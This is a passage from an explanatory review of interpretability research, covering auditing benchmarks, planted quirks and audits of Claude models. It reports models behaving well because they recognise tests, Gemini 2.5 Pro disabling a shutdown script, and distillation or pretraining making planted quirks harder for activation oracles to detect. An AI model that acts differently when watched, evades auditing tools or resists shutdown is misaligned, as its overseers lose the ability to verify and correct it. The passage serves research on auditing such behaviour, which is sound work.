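Karvonen and colleagues concede that nobody needs a tool to answer these questions, because anyone who can query the model can run the edit. They offer the benchmark as a stand-in for questions that such experiments can't answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected it was being tested. If a tool fails on questions we can check, that is a reason to trust it less on the others. But some of the edits may have effects that nobody could predict without running them, so it isn't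 clear how much better the tools could have done.

The same data can train models to predict their own behaviour. After this training, Qwen3-8B did about as well on such claims as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the conversation alone. But Llama-3.1, trained on the same data about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well, so there was no sign that Qwen used special access to its own internals. Models were also trained to explain their behaviour in their own words. Their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones by confidently describing effects that often didn't occur.

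### Whether planted behaviour is a fair stand-in

Activation oracles and SAEs have helped in some auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because planted behaviour leaves unusual traces. For example, if researchers have trained a model to keep a secret word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active just before the model answers but are absent from the prompt. The secret word will often be among them. An auditor can't use this strategy to explain the randomNum mistake, because the cause of that mistake is in the prompt.

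The contrast may exaggerate the difference between planted and natural behaviour, because the two kinds of test also involve different tasks. In an auditing game the investigator has to come up with the right hypothesis, while Karvonen and colleagues' predictor only has to judge one. A real model with a secret objective might also be more like the model with the secret word than like Gemma misreading a parameter name, since neither the objective nor the secret word would appear in the prompt.

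There is better evidence that planted behaviour can be unrealistically easy to find. Szablewski and colleagues tested three quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a fixation on submarines. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on average, but in only 10.8% when the model had learned it during its original training instead of in separate training afterwards. In those models, the quirk came from edited examples that made up less than 2.5% of the data in that stage.

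Distillation, which takes less compute, hid the quirks about as well. The researchers had a model with a quirk write ordinary conversations, then trained a clean model from a different family on them. The new model showed the quirk as often as its teacher, but activation oracles succeeded in only 16.3% of attempts on such models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the texts normally used to plant a quirk have an unnatural style, which leaves a trace in the model separate from the quirk itself. A model trained on another model's ordinary answers would not pick up that trace.

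Other choices had less predictable effects. Mixing in unrelated training data substantially reduced the oracles' success in two of eight comparisons, increased it in two and made little difference in four, although one might expect such data to hide a quirk. The submarine quirk was harder to find when the training examples were synthetic. The order of the training data hardly mattered, at least for the cake quirk, so these differences are unlikely to be just noise from training.

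Szablewski and colleagues conclude that a result from a single planted model means little on its own, and that benchmarks should include models made in many ways. This also applies to Pando, whose 720 models follow different rules but all learned them through the same kind of fine-tuning. RelP might help less with a rule that a model learned gradually during its original training.

Many of the better results in the study also depended on comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk. Developers can compare a model with its earlier versions, but those may have the same unwanted behaviour. Planting a behaviour is a reasonable way to test whether a tool can work at all, since researchers know the right answer, but success rates on models with planted behaviour are a poor guide to how often the tool will work on models without it.

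### What developers have used in audits of real models

The best-known case is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025). Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recounts that the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAE features had helped to reveal the problem. *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that features related to evaluations became more active in the later stages of training. But the most effective steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts rather than from SAEs.

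For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output. It again suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. According to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, while most other results barely changed. Anthropic suggested that the model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test, or that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse. If the second is right, the steering removed a safeguard that would also have worked in real use.

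An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs helped researchers find the training data responsible, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that researchers needed NLAs to think of this cause. They described the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 put faulty data of this kind among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. But they already knew the cause when they wrote the description, and guessing that faulty data is the cause is easier than finding that data.

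In its audit of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic looked for directions that correspond to emotions. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the system card, reports the surprising result that steering the model towards positive emotions made it take more destructive actions, while steering it towards negative ones made it take fewer. Anthropic also used a model that describes activations in words. These descriptions can contain made-up details, so the auditors gave more weight to concepts that recurred in the descriptions across a text.

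None of these accounts traces a tool to an entry on MIB's leaderboard. Attribution graphs are the most similar to MIB's circuits, but auditors use them to explore what a model is doing, not to find the smallest faithful circuit. Auditors also still use SAEs, which did poorly on MIB's variable track, but that track doesn't test whether features give auditors useful clues. But we can't tell from the audits how much the tools contributed, because measuring that would require a second team to do the same audit without them.

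### The dispute over what to measure

Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues that researchers should judge their work by proxy tasks, measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a practical goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, a proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in a current model. The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would make you believe you had made progress towards the goal. Its examples include finding a planted objective and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The second is close to what Karvonen and colleagues test.

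The team bases this argument on its own experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately they reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how accurate an SAE had to be or what it could do once it was accurate enough. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. It still considers SAEs useful for discovering unexpected things about a model, but no longer thinks they justify so much of the field's effort.

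The team also recommends trying simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to look inside the model.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, start from three standards for an explanation. It should be falsifiable (some test could prove it wrong), reproducible across runs and in new contexts, and able to predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet. They also have practical uses in mind, such as repairing models, but think those uses depend on getting the explanation right.

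Lee and colleagues' main example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Suppose that every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron determines whether the model picks the masculine form. The neuron may detect doctors, which would make the model biased, or it may detect men, which would not. Both explanations fit all the data, and only new cases, such as a female doctor, can show which is right. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods (SAEs, probes, attention maps and models built around human-defined concepts) against their three standards and find that none clearly meets all three. They don't rate circuit discovery.

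The best objection to proxy tasks is that a method can succeed at the task without anyone understanding why. In the two audits of test awareness, for example, misaligned behaviour might rise after steering because the steering revealed how the model really behaves, or because it damaged the model's ability to recognise misuse. Only the first is a success, but both produce the same score, so someone has to find out what the steering did. Google DeepMind acknowledges this difficulty and warns that a lie detector could score very well on a benchmark by catching only models that explicitly plan to lie. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical forum post, goes further and argues that when a field pursues both understanding and measurable results, the pursuit of results displaces the pursuit of understanding.

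Some critics also think proxy tasks discourage the most valuable research. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks and cites progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. Google DeepMind agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do.

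The best opposing argument is that an explanation can meet every scientific standard and still be about something unimportant. The explanation of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is falsifiable and led to a correct prediction about when the model would fail, but a researcher could spend years refining such explanations without learning how to audit a current model. Google DeepMind calls basic research without clear milestones "fumbling in the dark". It also asks for stronger justification for work on very small models, such as GPT-2 small, and on models with planted behaviour, because the findings may not carry over to the most capable models. Part of MIB and all of Pando fall into these categories.

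The two positions overlap in practice. Google DeepMind accepts testing a non-obvious prediction as a proxy task, and Lee and colleagues require explanations to make such predictions. They differ more over which predictions are worth testing. Lee and colleagues want a prediction to separate rival explanations, as the female doctor example does, while Google DeepMind wants it to concern behaviour that matters for safety. The steering of Opus 4.6 left open whether awareness of tests is part of how the model recognises misuse, and testing this would meet both requirements. If it is, suppressing that awareness should make the model more compliant even with harmful requests that look nothing like a test.
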